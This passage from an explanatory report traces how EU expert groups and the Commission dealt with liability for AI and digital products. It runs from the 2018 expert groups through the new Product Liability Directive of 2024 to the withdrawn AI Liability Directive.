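The European Commission described the working document that accompanied the strategy as a "first mapping" of the challenges and a basis for the liability group's work. The document drew on studies, public consultations and internal legal analysis, and it gave members a set of hypothetical accidents and open questions before they first met. They did not have to accept its analysis, since the Commission's staff stated that it represented their own views and was not a political commitment.

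### The High-Level Expert Group on AI

The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* gave the AI group the much broader task of recommending future AI policy, proposing ethics guidelines and steering the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested in AI. The list of topics for the guidelines included fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and privacy, but not liability.

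DG CNECT ran the AI group alone, and its Director-General appointed the members. The call provided for up to 30 members, including individuals, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. The NTF had only individuals as members, and DG CNECT managed it with two other departments.

The plan was for DG CNECT to "facilitate the group's interaction, as appropriate", with several other bodies, including "the expert group on liability", but it did not commit the groups to joint meetings or papers. In the same sentence, the European Commission described a group on the labour market as "future" but did not use that word for the liability group, which supports the view that the liability group was already on the register in March.

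The Commission cited the NTF and the AI group together in a footnote of its 2020 report on safety and liability, for the point that existing laws might not compensate victims in every case where they deserve it. The footnote shows that officials read the work of both groups, but not that the groups worked together.

### The guidance that never appeared

The guidance was meant to give consumers and producers legal clarity about defective products. In its report on the PLD twelve days after the strategy, the European Commission (2018) called product safety and liability "one essential aspect" of the policy response to AI. The PLD Formation then spent a year commenting on drafts.

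In mid-2019 the Commission still expected to publish the guidance, although it had not decided on the final form. Hogan Lovells reported on JD Supra that the Commission planned to hold the formation's next meeting in late 2019, after the guidance had come out. The formation met on 5 November 2019, but the guidance had still not come out.

The explanation came almost three years later, in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a staff paper supporting a proposal to replace the PLD. The experts had conflicting interpretations of the directive, so they could not reach a consensus "and the guidance was not completed". They disagreed on several matters:

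- **Software.** Some members thought the PLD covered only software that was physically embedded when the product went into circulation. Others insisted that it already covered software supplied separately.
- **Developers.** Some said that software developers counted as producers, and others said the opposite.
- **Modified products.** Members could not agree whether a firm that substantially modifies a product should count as the producer of a new one, as it does under EU safety rules.
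- **Proof.** They also disagreed about how far courts could use presumptions to help victims.

In the smart-home fire, whether anyone could sue the developer of a downloaded app under the PLD would depend on how these disagreements were resolved. The European Commission thought everyone could accept only one piece of guidance on software, that manufacturers are liable for software they embed before putting a product into circulation, and this would not have helped a victim of the downloaded app.

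The Commission's account is credible, because its officials were already compiling a paper in 2019 on the points that lacked consensus. But disagreement did not legally prevent the Commission from publishing the guidance, since it would have been the Commission's own document and expert groups can adopt advice by majority. The difficulty was practical, because guidance does not bind courts and producers who disputed the Commission's reading would have continued to do so until the Court of Justice ruled.

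The Commission also had a reason to stress the failure. In its public consultation of 2021 and 2022, 71 of 110 businesses and business associations opposed changing the law, and some asked for guidance instead. The Commission could now answer that it had tried guidance. Its stronger answer, which did not depend on the experts, was that guidance could not change limits written into the directive.

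### The NTF's report

The NTF finished its work later than planned. The Commission published its report on 21 November 2019, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The NTF concluded that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that features of new technologies such as complexity, self-learning and limited predictability could make claims too difficult or put the cost on the wrong party. It mainly recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk technologies and making it easier for victims to prove their claims. It saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, because existing people or organisations could answer for any harm the systems caused.

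Finally, the NTF rejected the "electronic person", which Parliament had put forward for study in 2017. Bertolini and Episcopo considered this too radical. They also criticised the NTF for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing who is liable, and for saying too little about how compulsory insurance and compensation funds would work. The complaint about evidence is only partly fair to the NTF, since the strict liability it proposed for operators would have changed who is liable. The complaint applies much better to what the Commission proposed in 2022.

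In January 2020, DG JUST told Parliament that the report was not the Commission's position. Eurosmart noted after the meeting that an AI initiative was expected in the coming months. The Commission published it, setting out its own views, on 19 February.

### The report on gaps in the rules

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), numbered COM(2020) 64, fulfilled the strategy's second promise about seven months late. It accompanied a White Paper on AI, a document in which the Commission sets out ideas for consultation before proposing any law.

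Much like the NTF, the Commission concluded that existing laws could in principle cope with the new technologies, but that the technologies' combined features could leave some victims without compensation they deserved. It suggested "certain adjustments" to the PLD and to national rules, depending on the risk of each application.

The Commission cited the NTF by name on three subjects in the main text. Each time it was more cautious than the NTF had been:

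| Subject | The NTF's recommendation | The Commission's response in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of safety rules | The burden of proof should shift to the party that broke them | Asked for views on easing or reversing the burden of proof for AI |
| AI that exposes the public to serious risks | Operators should be strictly liable | Asked for views on whether strict liability was needed, and whether to combine it with compulsory insurance |
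| Missing data logs | Courts should presume what the logs would have helped the victim to prove | Mentioned the problem while still considering whether to change the burden of proof |

The PLD Formation's contribution is harder to identify. Its job included helping with this report, as Freshfields wrote in 2018. The European Commission acknowledged the "input of the relevant experts groups" and described both formations in a footnote, but it did not attribute any specific point to the PLD Formation.

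Several passages in the 2020 report cover subjects that the PLD Formation had discussed, such as whether stand-alone software was a product and whether the moment of "putting into circulation" still made sense for products that change afterwards. But the Commission had raised both issues in its own working document before the experts met, so their presence in the report is weak evidence of the formation's influence. The NTF was also much easier to cite, because it had published a report.

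### The new Product Liability Directive

Once guidance had failed, the Commission turned to legislation. On 28 September 2022 it put forward its *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products*, which would replace the PLD. DG GROW, which had managed the PLD Formation, led the preparatory work.

The proposal settled the argument about software by defining both software and AI systems as products. Manufacturers would be liable for changes they made after sale, including through updates and machine learning. Victims would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, but courts could presume either in some complex cases. The proposal would also remove the EUR 500 threshold.

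The European Commission credited the group twice in the explanatory text. It wrote that the group's 2019 report, the White Paper and COM(2020) 64 had further analysed the PLD's shortcomings for digital technologies. It also said it had gathered advice from academics, consumer groups, industry and national authorities through the "2018-2020 Expert Group". This must refer at least partly to the PLD Formation, because the NTF had no members representing industry or governments. Both credits are general, whereas the Commission said two outside studies had informed the proposal "in particular".

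In the impact assessment, the Commission credited the expert group more specifically, with identifying AI-enabled and connected products as problematic. It nevertheless decided against easing the burden of proof only for certain types of product, because an AI-enabled toothbrush may be simple, while a chemical or a conventional machine may be very complex.

Several parts of the proposal resemble findings 13 to 15 of the NTF's report, on digital products, defects that appear after sale and proof, though the Commission may not have taken them from there. The 2018 evaluation had already found problems with software and proof, and most respondents to the later consultations wanted the law to cover software. The NTF would have denied the development risk defence to producers who still control updates, but the Commission proposed to keep it, adapt it to changes after sale, and stop member states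 from removing it.

Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2024). The result was Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after that date.

The PLD of 1985 will continue to apply to older products. Victims' rights under it can last ten years after a product enters circulation, so courts may still be applying its definitions in 2036. In those cases, the questions that divided the PLD Formation will remain open unless the Court of Justice answers them.

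### The AI Liability Directive

On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the *Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, for claims outside the PLD. Usually known as the AI Liability Directive, it dealt mainly with fault-based claims under national law. These include claims against companies that use AI systems, and claims for harm that the PLD does not cover, such as discrimination by recruitment software.

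The proposal relied on rebuttable presumptions, under which a court treats a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. A company's failure to meet the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, would be an important trigger. The European Commission called these presumptions the "least interventionist tool" and argued that a full reversal of the burden of proof might discourage innovation. It left strict liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, for a later review. The proposal therefore omitted the NTF's recommendation on operators, on which the Commission had asked for views in 2020.

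The Commission nevertheless traced the proposal's preparatory work to the creation of the NTF in 2018, and credited the 2019 report with assessing the challenges that AI poses to national liability rules. It then supplemented the report with three outside studies, on comparative law, behavioural economics and economic effects. This credit is clearer than any in the texts on product liability, but it is for analysing the problem, not for choosing presumptions as the remedy.

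Parliament and the Council never adopted the proposal. In 2024 the Commission's staff prepared an updated text, *Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2024), to take account of the final AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

National law therefore continued to govern fault-based claims and claims against operators. The European Commission had warned in 2022 that this could lead to different rules in each country, noting that the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. If a defective delivery robot injures a pedestrian, its producer will be strictly liable anywhere in the EU, but whether its operator has to pay without being at fault will depend on where the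 accident happens.
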